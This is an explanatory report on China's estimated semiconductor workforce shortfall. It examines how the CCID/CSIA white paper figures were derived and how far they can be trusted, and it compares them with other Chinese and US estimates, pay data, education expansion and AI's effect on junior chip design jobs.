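# The Estimated Shortfall of Semiconductor Workers in China's Chip Industry

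## What is the shortfall, and who estimated it?

China's chip industry has reported a shortage of workers since at least the late 2010s, usually estimated at 200,000 to 300,000 people. The estimate covers the whole integrated circuit (IC) industry. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Most of the numbers originated in a series of workforce white papers from two bodies close to the Chinese government, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA). Analysts still quote these numbers when assessing whether China can make its own AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models.

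The best-known version of the estimate outside China is in a March 2023 Reuters story, *China tackles chip talent shortage with new courses, higher pay*. Horwitz (2023) reported that China was about 200,000 industry workers short that year, citing a white paper that CCID and CSIA published jointly. The founder of a Shanghai recruitment agency also told him that the average entry-level engineer's salary had doubled since 2018, from roughly 200,000 yuan a year to 400,000. The 400,000 figure looks high for the industry as a whole. In November 2022, the head of the recruitment website Zhaopin put average pay for "core positions" at 18,335 yuan a month, or about 220,000 a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The agency founder may have been thinking of the graduates his clients compete for.

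The shortfall of 200,000 workers is a projection, not a count of vacant posts. It is the number of workers that forecasters expect the industry to need in a future year, minus the number it employs now.

### From design to packaging

A chip goes through three stages, and the white papers divide the workforce in the same way.

Design comes first, when engineers decide what the chip has to do and split it into functional blocks. Software turns their description into a list of logic gates and connections, and a second group of engineers plans the physical layout and checks it against the limits of the manufacturing process and the power budget. In *2023 中国 IC独角兽企业研究报告*, an industry report that CCID's consulting arm co-wrote, 王, 王 and colleagues (2023) report that 89.74% of Chinese design staff have at least a bachelor's degree and 43.24% have at least a master's. Design firms commonly own no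 factory. Taiwan's National Development Council, in a survey of the industry there, defines them as companies that have their chips made in someone else's plant.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Its machines repeatedly grow thin films on the wafer, project the circuit pattern onto it with light, etch away material along the pattern, implant ions to change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. Fabs need engineers to tune each step and keep the machines running, but they also need many technicians and operators. At the end of 2019, 47.7% of the staff of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, had no bachelor's degree, according to *China's semiconductor self-sufficiency drive needs to strengthen development of talent and skills*, a South China Morning Post article that Tsinghua University reposted.

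In the last stage, workers cut the wafer into separate chips, wire each one into a protective package and test it. Operators and technicians, who do much of this work too, were already scarce in 2020. Li Qiang, a Zhaopin executive, told an industry conference that September that they made up 16.5% of the demand for staff but only 6% of the supply, while administrative posts had too many candidates. His talk appears in *企业在IC人才培养中应进一步发挥作用* (2020), a page of conference reports in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报). The "talent" in the white papers' titles therefore includes many workers whom English readers would not call talent.

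### The compilers and their interests

CCID is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the chip industry. Its consulting arm, CCID Consulting, also publishes market research. CSIA is the industry's semi-official trade body.

Both have a stake in the subject. They co-hosted the September 2020 conference at which Li spoke, together with a district government in Nanjing and the microelectronics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The event was also the opening ceremony for a chip training base in the city. The list of compilers had grown a year later, when *确保全球半导体贸易不受阻碍* (沈, 2021) named four for the 2020–2021 edition: CCID, CSIA, an alliance of university microelectronics schools, and Ambow Education, a training company. Schools and training companies gain from higher enrolment, chip firms gain when the state pays to enlarge the pool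 of candidates, and a large estimate can help a ministry justify its training programmes. Nothing in the published figures points to deliberate inflation, but none of the compilers had a reason to keep the estimate low. Even the most detailed press coverage comes from China Electronics News, which has its offices in the CCID building in Beijing.

The initials CSIA cause some confusion because both the trade association and the China Semiconductor Investment Alliance use them. The trade association endorsed its own workforce report in Hefei in November 2022. A month later, the Chinese research firm JW Insights released a different one at the alliance's annual meeting in the same city, according to Yuan's *JW Insights releases 2022 China IC Talents Report*.

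### The white papers, edition by edition

The full white papers do not seem to be freely available online, and the figures in circulation come from press reports, which do not always agree.

TechNode's *中国集成电路产业人才呈稀缺状态,去年底人才缺口达32万人* (2018) and Asia Times (2018) both give a workforce of 400,000 and a gap of 320,000 for the 2017–2018 edition. Asia Times lists the publishers as CCID and a software and chip promotion centre under the same ministry. It doesn't mention CSIA, so the familiar label "CCID and CSIA white paper" may not fit the earliest figures. The next edition appeared in December 2019, when a CCID research director presented it at that year's industry conference. 中国电子报 (2019) reported from his talk that the workforce had grown by 61,000 in a year and that supply was improving.

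Accounts of the white paper's 2019–2020 edition differ on who compiled it and how large the gap is. Huanqiu's *芯片行业遭遇“人才之渴” 多重堵点待疏通* names CCID as lead compiler and gives the gap for 2022 as more than 200,000. Tech Wire Asia's *China is fighting a chronic talent shortage in the semiconductor industry* gives a gap of about 250,000 and a workforce of 510,000. *JW Insights' white paper points to a severe shortage of IC talents*, by 依然, gives the forecast demand as 744,500 and credits the white paper to JW Insights. Subtracting the workforce from that demand leaves a gap of 234,500, which could loosely be rounded to either published figure.

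The compilers renamed the 2020–2021 edition a "talent development report". The article that Tsinghua University reposted attributes to CSIA a forecast that the industry would need 760,000 workers and be 200,000 short in 2022–2023. *The latest JW Insights' Talent Report sheds light on a staggering demand* (Yuan, June 2023) presented almost the same numbers, 766,500 and 200,000, as a new finding by JW Insights. The firm most likely reused the older forecast. Reuters probably drew on the 2020–2021 edition too, because the figure and the year match. If so, its number was already out of date in March 2023.

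A newer edition came out on 18 November 2022, judging by Trivium China's *It’s a great time to be a chip engineer* (2022). The compilers surveyed more than 2,000 companies and over 400 educational institutions. Communications Today's *China to come up well short on needed chip talent* puts the workforce at 570,700 at the end of 2021. China Daily's *Semiconductor industry to overcome challenges* quotes CCID Consulting's figure of 220,000 for the resulting gap by 2024.

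| Edition | Published | Workforce | Forecast demand | Target year | Reported gap | Demand minus workforce | Press source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | August 2018 | 400,000 (end of 2017) | 720,000 | 2020 | 320,000 | 320,000 | TechNode; Asia Times |
| 2018–2019 | December 2019 | 461,000 (end of 2018) | 722,000 | around 2021 | 261,000 | 261,000 | 中国电子报 |
| 2019–2020 | by May 2021 | 510,000 (end of 2019) | 744,500 | 2022 | over 200,000, or about 250,000 | 234,500 | Huanqiu; Tech Wire Asia; 依然 |
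| 2020–2021 | autumn 2021 | 541,000 (2020) | 760,000 to 766,500 | 2022–2023 | 200,000 | 219,000 to 225,500 | Tsinghua University; Yuan |
| 2021–2022 | November 2022 | 570,700 (end of 2021) | 789,000 | 2024 | 220,000 | 218,300 | South China Morning Post; Communications Today; China Daily |

Searches for a 2022–2023 edition turn up nothing, and the November 2022 report is the latest in the series that can be traced.

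The gap shrank by about 100,000 over the five editions. Between the first and the last, the workforce grew by some 171,000, while forecast demand rose by only 69,000, even though the target year moved from 2020 to 2024. But workforce growth was slowing, from 61,000 people added in 2018 to about 30,000 in 2021.

Part of the reason was that most graduates in chip-related subjects did not join the industry. In 2018, 38,000 of 199,000 did, or 19%, up 7 percentage points from 2017. In 2020, the share was 13.8% of about 210,000 graduates, or about 29,000 people. These swings may be partly due to differences in which degrees the compilers counted as related.

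### Where the missing workers would go

In 2020, the workforce had 199,600 people in design, 181,200 in manufacturing and 160,200 in packaging and testing, so nearly two-thirds worked outside design.

The editions differ on where the need is greatest. The 2019–2020 edition forecast a need for 270,400 people in design, 264,300 in manufacturing and 209,800 in packaging and testing in 2022. That was 46% more people in manufacturing and 35% more in design than actually worked there in 2020. Two editions later, the forecast for 2024 was 325,200 people in design, 63% more than in 2020, and 36% more in manufacturing and packaging combined.

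Fabs may still have had more trouble finding people than design firms. In the 2018–2019 edition, 17.1% of manufacturing staff had left voluntarily over the year, compared with 9.8% of design staff. Li Pei, an analyst at JW Insights, told the South China Morning Post that investment had made design salaries more competitive, but that manufacturing jobs had not become more popular with jobseekers.

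A headcount does not capture all of the shortage. The 2018–2019 edition lists a lack of innovative researchers, experienced leaders and people with practical engineering skills. Tech Wire Asia reported in 2021 that analysts at the investment bank China International Capital Corporation saw the problem as the quality of the workforce, above all the scarcity of leaders in manufacturing, rather than the number of workers.

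### Peking University's estimate and the 200,000–300,000 range

A second estimate comes from the China Institute for Educational Finance Research at Peking University. Its researchers found that the shortfall had doubled, from 150,000 in 2015 to about 300,000 in 2019, according to Che, in *China’s semiconductor industry faces a growing talent shortage*. Unlike the white papers' figures, these are for past years. They also rise up to 2019, while the white papers' figures fall from the 2017–2018 edition onwards. Press accounts don't make clear whether the institute made its own count or worked from the white papers, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

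The range was in print by August 2020, before the Peking University report came out. Caixin's *How China Can Overcome Its Talent Deficit and Become a Chipmaking Power* (2020), an editorial in the Chinese business magazine, put the skills gap at around 200,000 to 300,000 people and credited the white paper. None of the reported editions contains such a range. The two that had certainly appeared by then gave 320,000 and 261,000, and the lower bound may be an early rounding of the 2019–2020 figure. Later, Peking University's estimate of 300,000 supported the top of the range, and the last two editions, at 200,000 and 220,000, supported the bottom. The range is a collection of single estimates for different years between 2019 and 2024, not a margin of error around one measurement.

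## How is the figure calculated, and how far can it be trusted?

The gap in each edition comes from a single subtraction. For the latest, it is the 789,000 people needed in 2024 minus the 570,700 employed at the end of 2021:

789,000 − 570,700 = 218,300

Many of the 218,300 jobs would be posts that firms had not yet created, and the subtraction leaves out everyone who would join the industry before 2024. Any industry that is expected to grow has a gap of this kind, even if firms fill every new post immediately. By this method, an industry with 570,700 workers and growth of 11.4% a year will always appear to be about 218,300 people short over three years. The South China Morning Post's statement that demand would exceed local supply by a third compared the number of jobs expected in 2024 with the number of workers in 2021.

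The headline number is therefore a growth forecast. Two earlier forecasts in the series can be checked against a later count for the target year, and in both cases the workforce had grown by less than half as much as the compilers projected.

### What the compilers disclose

No press account explains how the compilers chose the more than 2,000 companies in their latest survey, how many replied, or how they scaled the answers up to the whole industry.

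There is one clue to how they forecast demand. According to 依然, the 2019–2020 estimate rested on the industry's development trend and the "corresponding per capita output value". That suggests a simple division:

workers needed = forecast output ÷ output per worker

If the number of workers needed was calculated by dividing industry sales by sales per worker, the estimated shortfall depends heavily on the productivity assumed. An industry with sales of 1,000 billion yuan needs about 667,000 people at 1.5 million yuan per worker, but only 556,000 at 1.8 million. The difference of 111,000 is half the published gap.

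It is also unclear whether the compilers allow for people who leave the industry. They do ask about resignations (中国电子报 reported a voluntary quit rate of 14.3% for 2018), but an engineer who moves from one chip firm to another doesn't change the total. Firms do have to replace people who retire or move to another industry. If 3% of the workforce left the industry each year, firms would have to hire about 51,000 people over three years to keep the workforce the same size. The published calculation doesn't include these replacements, so on this point the estimated gap may be too low.

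The figure also depends on who counts as a chip industry worker. *集成电路人才缺口逐步缓解* (诸, 2020) reports that the white paper covers people "directly" engaged in the industry. But *JW Insights Report releases latest profile of professionals* (Li) reports that 135 listed chip companies alone had 456,600 employees in 2021, which is 80% of the white paper's total for the entire industry. *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China*, Simon's 2023 testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, puts the number of design firms at more than 2,800. The remaining 114,000 workers could hardly have staffed all the unlisted design firms, fabs and packaging plants. The listed companies' totals probably include staff who work abroad or on other products.

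The growth rates are harder to reconcile. Staff numbers at the listed companies rose by 17.5% in 2021, while the white paper's estimate of the workforce rose by 5.5%. Listed firms may have drawn people away from unlisted ones. The white paper may also have missed some of the growth, in which case the comparison below understates the accuracy of its forecasts.

### The forecasts against later counts

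| Forecast | Extra workers needed | Implied growth per year | Extra workers recorded | Share of the need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720,000 by 2020 | 320,000 | 21.6% | 141,000 | 44% |
| 722,000 by about 2021 | 261,000 | 16.1% | 109,700 | 42% |
| 744,500 by 2022 | 232,600 | 13.3% | 58,800 after two years | 25% |
| 766,500 by 2023 | 225,500 | 12.3% | 29,700 after one year | 13% |
| 789,000 by 2024 | 218,300 | 11.4% | no later count | – |

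The 2018 white paper's forecast for 2020 was 179,000 too high, and the next edition's forecast for 2021 was 151,300 too high. (The third row uses the more exact count of 511,900 workers for the end of 2019.) The later forecasts have no count for their target years, but the workforce at first grew more slowly than they required. To reach 766,500 in 2023, the industry had to add about 75,000 people a year, but it added only 29,700 in 2021, which left almost 98,000 to add in each of the next two years. Each edition's forecast implied slower growth than the last, but still faster than the 5% or 6% a year that the white papers were by then recording.

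One explanation is that the demand was real and firms couldn't meet it, so the industry grew less than it could have. There is some evidence for this. Simon describes a "chaotic" market in which chip firms poached each other's staff, and quotes the co-founder of a training school on employees who tripled their salaries by moving through three companies.

The industry's sales in those years better fit the other explanation, that it never needed so many people. CCID's outlook for 2019, *2019年中国集成电路产业发展形势展望*, forecast sales growth of 18.1%, after more than 20% in each of the previous two years, and attributed the expected slowdown to trade friction and a weaker world market. Actual growth was 15.8%, according to Huanqiu's *我国集成电路产业发展年均复合增长率超20% 我国今年第三季度新增集成电路相关企业1.9万家* (2020). JW Insights reported that sales rose by 18.2% to 1,045.83 billion yuan in 2021, which implies growth of roughly 17%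 in 2020. The workforce grew by 11% in 2019, 5.7% in 2020 and 5.5% in 2021.

The white paper may have judged the industry's growth about right but assumed that sales per worker would hardly change. CCID's outlook implies sales of about 657 billion yuan in 2018, or 1.43 million yuan for each of that year's 461,000 workers. At that rate, by a rough calculation, the industry would have needed about 733,000 workers to reach its 2021 sales, close to the white paper's forecast of 722,000 for around 2021. It reached those sales with 570,700.

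Higher prices account for part of the sales growth, because chips were scarce worldwide in 2021. An industry can also sell many more ordinary chips while it lacks the engineers to develop advanced ones. But a lack of 150,000 workers seems unlikely to have held back total sales by much. Average pay reportedly rose 4.75% in 2019, to 12,326 yuan a month, which doesn't suggest an extreme general shortage either.

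If a forecast of demand is too high, the excess can be mistaken for a shortage once the target year arrives. In May 2021, JW Insights put the number of IC positions in 2020 at 720,000 and the gap at 200,000, as 依然 reported. The 720,000 is almost certainly the white paper's old forecast for that year. The difference between that forecast and the actual workforce is about 180,000, which could include jobs that were never created as well as unfilled ones.

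### How many graduates join the industry

The white papers often present the gap alongside the small share of graduates who enter the industry, which was 13.77% in 2020, or about 28,900 people. JW Insights' *Most Chinese high-education graduates with IC majors turned to work in other* (2021) puts the previous year's share at 12.92% of about 200,000 graduates, or 25,800 people. For graduates alone to supply 75,000 new workers a year, about 36% of them would have had to join the industry.

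The count of relevant graduates is broad. Almost a quarter of the 2019 graduates had qualifications below a bachelor's degree, and only 6% had a master's or a doctorate. China's 28 "demonstration" microelectronics schools produced 7,410 graduates in 2020. Most of the roughly 180,000 graduates who did not join the chip industry that year were probably not trained chip engineers.

Simon cites a 2021 report by the recruitment company 51job that gives a much larger intake, with 67,000 recruits from campuses and 236,000 from the wider job market. Some of the difference may come from graduates in other subjects, such as chemistry or mechanical engineering, whom fabs also hire. But the 51job totals don't fit the white paper's workforce figures. If firms had really hired 303,000 people in 2021 while the workforce grew by 29,700, about 273,000 people, or half of all staff, must have left their jobs.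 DIGITIMES gives an attrition rate of 20.7% for that year, which would mean about 112,000 departures. 51job may have counted job openings rather than hires, or covered a broader industry.

The shortfall depends heavily on how many recruits are assumed to enter the industry each year. Subtracting three years of recruits from the gap of 218,300 leaves about 132,000 at 28,900 recruits a year, but only about 17,000 at 67,000 a year. Neither result is a good estimate, because both ignore people who leave the industry and people who join it from other jobs. They show, however, that the published figure would be much lower if the compilers projected supply as well as demand.

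### Why another estimate is only 35,000

Arm China, which licenses chip designs, and the consultancy Beyond Consulting published a very different number in July 2023. They estimated that Chinese chip firms had wanted to hire 199,300 people in 2022 and that the supply was 164,300, leaving a gap of about 35,000. This hiring gap is the number of posts firms want to fill in a single year minus the number of candidates for them.

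The hiring gap and the white paper's projected gap of 200,000 can both be correct. The white paper covers three years of expansion and leaves out new recruits, whereas the hiring gap covers one year and compares the number of candidates with the number of posts. The hiring figures also include posts left by departing workers. At the 18% attrition rate that DIGITIMES reports for 2022, firms with 570,700 workers would have had to replace about 103,000, roughly half of the posts they wanted to fill. A worker who moves from one chip firm to another adds one vacancy and one candidate, so the hiring gap does not change.

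The remaining 97,000 posts would be for expansion, more than the 73,000 a year in the white paper's forecast for 2024. So the two estimates do not really conflict on how many people firms said they wanted, but they differ on how many were available.

The estimate of 35,000 probably understates the number of posts without a suitable candidate. Its "supply" is the number of résumés that jobseekers submitted, including 47,300 from recent graduates (Li, 2024, *Demand for IC talent trends upward in 2024*). Although there were nearly as many jobseekers as jobs, many applicants would not have suited the open posts.

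### How American estimates compare

The best-known American figure comes from *Chipping Away*, a 2023 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Oxford Economics. It forecast that the US industry would grow from about 345,000 jobs to 460,000 by 2030, and that 67,000 of the 115,000 new jobs might go unfilled if students kept completing degrees at the current rate. Unlike the Chinese method, this one allows for new graduates. The Chinese method would put the American gap at all 115,000 jobs, or a third of the workforce. That is not far below China's 38%, though it covers seven years instead of three.

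In July 2026 the American press, including the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* (2026), reported a projected US shortfall of 157,000 chip workers by 2030. The figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which worked with the foundation of the chip industry association SEMI and with the US National Science Foundation. According to TMTPost's *报告显示：美半导体行业面临高技能人才短缺，预计2030年缺口近16万人*, the analysis draws on a survey of employers. *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* (In Business Phoenix) puts demand at 189,000 additional full-time workers between 2026 and 2030. The analysts must therefore expect supply to cover only about 32,000 of them.

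| Estimate | Period | Demand | Supply | Gap | Gap as share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese white paper, 2021–2022 edition | 2021–2024 | all workers needed in 2024 | workers employed in 2021 | 218,300 | 38% |
| Arm China and Beyond Consulting | 2022 | posts to fill that year | résumés submitted | 35,000 | 6% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | 2023–2030 | new jobs | expected new workers | 67,000 | 19% |
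| McKinsey, 2026 | 2026–2030 | additional workers needed | expected new workers | 157,000 | 46% |

The two American figures are for the same industry and the same year, but one is more than twice the other. McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) also gives a range for the 2029 gap, from about 59,000 to 146,000 workers, apparently depending on how many workers new training programmes would supply. McKinsey assumed that 52% of engineering graduates would take engineering jobs and that 3% of those would go into semiconductors. A small change in that 3% would move the result by thousands of people. McKinsey published the assumption, so readers can dispute it.

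### How old figures stay in use

Simon's testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission shows how the Chinese figures reach policymakers abroad. He put the "existing and projected shortage" at 200,000 to 300,000, which combines unfilled jobs with forecast ones. His draft lacked references. He took some of the 2020–2021 edition's numbers from an article on a Chinese website, and wrote that demand in 2023 would reach 76,500, with a shortfall of over 200,000. The demand figure should be 766,500, since a shortfall cannot be larger than demand. He also dated the 4.75% pay rise to 2020 and credited it to the 2020–2021 edition, although 诸 had already reported it from the previous edition.

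Chinese sources make similar mistakes. In 2018 Asia Times, citing the white paper, reported that fewer than 30,000 new graduates entered the industry each year. In June 2023, Yuan's account of a JW Insights report presented this figure as the total number of IC graduates, but the actual total is about seven times higher.

American sources also reuse old estimates. The Semiconductor Industry Association repeated its estimated shortfall of 67,000 workers in its 2026 report on the state of the industry. Huxiu's *6.7万半导体人才缺口背后* (2026) reminded Chinese readers that the figure came from a 2023 model and was not a new count.

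The Chinese figure was still in the news in October 2026, when *芯片人才市场“两头难”* (张, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, cited a gap of 300,000. Its source was a Shanghai alliance of chip firms and schools, which in May 2024 had attributed the number to the white paper. The closest figure in any known edition is 320,000, from August 2018, a forecast for 2020 that turned out to be 179,000 too high.

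## Is China still short of chip workers in 2026?

China's chip industry now has roughly enough ordinary staff but too few highly skilled ones, according to Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of CSIA and head of its design branch. He told an industry summit in Shenzhen on 26 June 2026 that the supply of low- and mid-level staff basically met demand (每日经济新闻, *八成以上集成电路设计企业为小微企业*, 2026). In a December 2022 speech, he had described a general shortage, of leaders as well as "general engineers and technicians" (quoted in Yuan, *Rising graduate number and cautious hiring plans set higher bars*, 2023).

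Wei gave no numbers for either level, but his view still deserves some weight because CSIA has little reason to play down a shortage.

He also said that China had about 3,900 chip design firms and that 87% of them had fewer than 100 employees, a share he considered too high. In 2021 there were about 2,800 firms. The spread of small firms may be worsening the shortage of experienced engineers, since each firm needs its own to lead projects and few can afford to train them.

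### The expansion of chip education

In August 2020 China's cabinet called for IC science to become a first-level discipline, the top tier in the official list of university subjects, and the change took effect that December. Until then, chip research had been a branch of electronic science and technology. Simon explains that the new status allowed universities to build a full curriculum, recruit professors and admit students under the subject's own name.

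Tsinghua University opened a chip school in April 2021. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan and Peking University opened theirs later that year, within a day of each other, according to Che in *Peking University joins China’s semiconductor push with new school dedicated to chips*. The state also paid for teaching and research platforms that universities run with companies. Fudan University's platform received 470 million yuan and Xiamen University's received 200 million.

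Horwitz reported that master's enrolments in chip engineering at ten top universities nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, to 2,893. That is still small compared with a projected gap of 200,000 workers.

Private schools offered a faster route, mostly to people with degrees in related subjects such as materials science. One Shanghai school charged 2,000 to 4,000 yuan for courses such as a 60-day introduction to designing and verifying a simple processor. Simon puts the price of a course lasting several months at 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. He adds that employers were often disappointed with the schools' graduates, and that the schools struggled to find competent teachers.

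Nobody seems to have published a national total of chip-related graduates for 2025 or 2026. The last precise figure is for 2020, when there were 210,000 graduates and fewer than one in seven joined the industry. Simon's "over 200,000" for 2022 may be the same number, rounded. But the effect of the expansion is reaching employers about now. The first enlarged classes of master's and doctoral students are graduating in 2025 and 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *年薪35万，月加班80小时*, a Yicai article about young recruits to the memory-chip maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT).

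### Why more graduates did not mean more usable engineers

Many of the courses were out of date. Simon found textbooks that lagged behind current technology and lecturers with little contact with industry. Recent graduates and academics told Horwitz that Chinese universities tend to reward professors for publishing papers, rather than for teaching methods that a company could use. *China Educating and Training Its Next Generation Workforce*, a 2023 report by the USCC, the commission that heard Simon's testimony, found that Chinese universities had weak links with industry except at the most elite level.

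Manufacturing is especially hard to teach on a campus. *多主体协同培养半导体人才的国际经验与启示* (王素梅 and 张秋菊, 2025) puts the cost of building a fab at $6 billion for 28-nanometre chips and $16 billion for more advanced 5-nanometre chips. A single lithography machine of the newest type costs $380 million. No university can buy such equipment, so students have to learn on somebody else's. The Dutch lithography company ASML is paying for a new cleanroom at Eindhoven University of Technology, where the two plan to train 40 doctoral students a year together. In China, more than 60% of chip engineering students were graduating without any internship in the field, according to a 2022 survey by the research firm ICWise.

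王素梅 and 张秋菊 also doubt that the new discipline covers the right subjects. They argue that it concentrates on circuits and systems and does little for the physics and chemistry behind new materials and processes.

Design students can do more of their work on a computer, but they seldom find out whether their designs function. To find out, they need a tape-out, in which a fab makes a small trial batch of the design. Some employers ask applicants whether they have been through one, because it exposes mistakes that a simulation can miss. Fang Wan, a new doctor of microelectronics given that pseudonym in 张's October article, said a student's digital chip costs at least 300,000 yuan to make on a reasonably modern process. That is about what the average chip job advertised in 2026 pays in a year. He said most students only build models in a simulator.

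But Wang Pan, co-founder of the chip firm Thorsianway Microelectronics, told Zhang that today's students get many more chances to make a chip and work with a production line than students did ten years ago, and graduate with much better practical skills.

Even a well-trained graduate needs years of practice. Wang estimates that an engineer needs three to five years of project work to become fully capable. Richard Chang (张汝京), the founder of SMIC, estimates five years for modest competence and ten for real mastery. TMTPost's *涌入半导体的年轻人* (2026) reports that new process engineers in a fab spend their first years watching over a single step, such as lithography or growing thin films, and take charge of a project or product line only around the fifth year. The expansion has therefore produced mainly beginners so far. By Wang's estimate, a student who entered one of the new schools in 2021 and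 took a three-year master's degree would become fully capable between 2027 and 2029.

### What pay shows about scarcity

Salaries provide evidence about the shortage that is independent of the white papers. If firms cannot find enough people, they should raise pay, and until 2022 they did. The Shanghai recruiter says entry-level pay doubled between 2018 and early 2023. Wang recalls that salaries for engineers with three to five years' experience could triple in 2021 and 2022, when many new chip firms were opening.

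The boom then faded. The pay-data firm 薪智 (Xinzhi) takes the median monthly pay for each type of job in each city, works out how much it has changed in a year, and averages the changes. 薪智's *2025 芯片设计行业白皮书* (2025) gives these results:

| Year | Pay growth in chip design | Pay growth in all industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

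By 2024 chip designers' pay was rising no faster than other workers', and hiring had fallen. 薪智 counted 53,748 openings in chip design in the second quarter of 2023 and 22,940 in the last quarter of 2024, a drop of 57%. The first signs had appeared in the winter of 2022–2023. Yuan reported that the recruitment company 51job spoke to recruiters at 100 companies that winter and found that the semiconductor industry was cutting its hiring plans more clearly than any other.

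The white paper had forecast a shortage of 220,000 workers in 2024, about 120,000 of them in design, but design firms were hiring less that year and giving ordinary raises. That is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. Some specialists may still have been scarce, since a median is little guide to the best-paid people in a field.

Demand has since recovered. China's IC sales grew 20.2% in 2025, to 1,733 billion yuan. The recruitment site Liepin recorded 5.1% more IC jobs that year than in 2024, with average advertised pay up 8.1% to about 256,000 yuan a year. In the first nine months of 2026, new chip postings were 22.2% higher than a year earlier, and average advertised pay was up 8.8% to 291,900 yuan. A headhunter quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Chip Talent Market Splits as Experience Trumps Degrees* said demand was growing fastest for designers of AI-related processors and was fairly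 stable in consumer electronics and security equipment.

The pay growth figures of 2% and 8.8% don't form a single series, because the two sources measure pay differently. 薪智 compares pay for the same job in the same city and covers only design. Liepin averages the salaries in new advertisements across the industry, so its figure rises whenever firms advertise a larger share of senior jobs, even if no single job pays more. Advertised pay can also rise in a weak market. In 薪智's data, it rose by 6% between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, while the number of openings fell by more than half.

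Liepin's two sets of figures aren't quite consistent either. An 8.8% rise to 291,900 yuan implies an average of about 268,000 in the first nine months of 2025, but Liepin gave 256,000 for that whole year. It probably defined the industry differently in each set. The recovery in job postings looks real, but how much more firms now pay for the same work is less certain.

Firms also seem to be competing less aggressively on pay than in 2021. An insider at a listed AI chip company told Zhang that even top people now get raises of only 10% to 20% when they change jobs. The scarcest of them, AI chip architects and advanced packaging specialists, still earn very high salaries.

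### The squeeze on new graduates

Most of the new jobs are not for beginners. In January–September 2026, 31.86% of Liepin's postings asked for three to five years' experience, and 30.48% asked for five to ten years. The second group was also growing fastest, by 26.4%. The remaining 38% must have included some jobs for people with more than ten years' experience, so less than 38% of postings were open to people with under three years.

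Fang Wan, who looked for work this year, said that four years ago a chip degree from a famous university was enough to get an offer. Companies now receive hundreds or thousands of applications and can pick someone who has both the degree and an internship in exactly the right field. A circuit designer at GigaDevice, a chip firm that shares a founder with CXMT, told 张 that a few years ago the interviews were not very hard once a candidate had passed the first screening, but that firms have become stricter as newly trained people enter the market.

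The available figures suggest that companies have not cut the number of places for graduates, at least for 2026, though Fang believes they have. Graduate openings for chip engineers on the recruitment site Zhaopin rose by 21.0% in January–May, according to 上观新闻's *AI最热，智造不冷，新质产业人才需求图谱来了* (2026). Campus openings of all kinds on another site, Maimai, grew by only 3.56% over the same months, according to 证券时报's *脉脉高聘：1-5月新发校招AI岗位量增长47.30% 硬科技赛道热度显著攀升*. CXMT doubled its staff from 9,605 at the end of 2023 to 19,298 at the end of 2025, and 63% of them were 30 or younger.

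The squeeze more likely comes from the number of applicants. Several chip firms, including CXMT and the AI chip designer Cambricon, have entered Maimai's list of the employers that graduates of leading universities search for most. According to DIGITIMES's *China's AI talent demand spreads into chips, rare earths, and new materials* (2026), graduates in computer science and software engineering are losing ground in pay to those in "hard tech" subjects, which gives chip firms more candidates to choose from. No source gives the number of applicants per graduate chip job, so this explanation is a guess.

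Pay for beginners varies widely. The graduate chip jobs on Zhaopin offered an average of 13,377 yuan a month, or about 160,000 a year, and those that required a master's degree or doctorate offered 18,777 a month, or about 225,000 a year. CXMT offered one new researcher about 350,000 a year. TMTPost gives an average starting salary of 523,000 yuan for semiconductor research and development. If Zhaopin's figures are roughly right, that average must cover only a small group at leading firms.

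The TMTPost feature draws on the accounts of a handful of anonymous jobseekers and is enthusiastic about the industry, but its stories fit Wei's assessment. A chemical engineering graduate received five offers. Another student had to settle for a production job at a leading firm in 2026, although two younger colleagues had easily found research jobs at such firms in 2025. An engineer who had been advertising research vacancies on social media for months without finding a suitable candidate said the production lines were not short of people. Many graduates can get into the industry but struggle to get the kind of job they trained for.

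### AI and junior design jobs

AI may further reduce the demand for beginners. Fang told 张 that AI can generate 80% to 90% of the code in the upper layers of chip design, where engineers write code that describes what a circuit should do. He expects fewer junior coding jobs as engineers spend more time breaking problems into parts and directing the AI. He thinks the lower layers, such as materials, individual devices and circuits drawn transistor by transistor, are much harder to automate.

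The estimate is believable because this code resembles ordinary software, which AI already writes well. But it is one new graduate's impression, and he now works for an internet company. It also covers only the share of code, not the share of work. Engineers still have to decide what to build and check that the design does what they intended, and a mistake not caught before tape-out is expensive.

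AI has had no clear effect on hiring yet. Graduate openings for chip engineers rose 21%, which is evidence against a collapse in junior jobs, although the figure doesn't separate coding from other work. The three fastest-growing chip jobs on Liepin in 2026 were digital back-end engineers, who turn a finished description into a physical layout (up 121%), equipment engineers (up 83%) and analogue layout engineers (up 76%). None of these jobs mainly involves writing high-level code. AI taking over such code would produce this pattern, but new fabs and more chip projects would produce much the same one.

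Chang thinks AI could also shorten the five to ten years an engineer needs to mature. If it doesn't, firms that let AI do their beginners' work will have fewer engineers around 2030 with three to five years' experience, the level chip employers now ask for most often in job postings.

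## How much does the shortage limit China's ability to make AI chips?

The worker shortage probably has little effect on how many AI chips China makes in 2026. The main limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and feed it data quickly. The shortage of experienced workers has more effect on how soon China can make enough HBM and design better processors, because both depend on a small number of specialists. Nobody seems to have measured how large that effect is.

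### AI chip output in 2026

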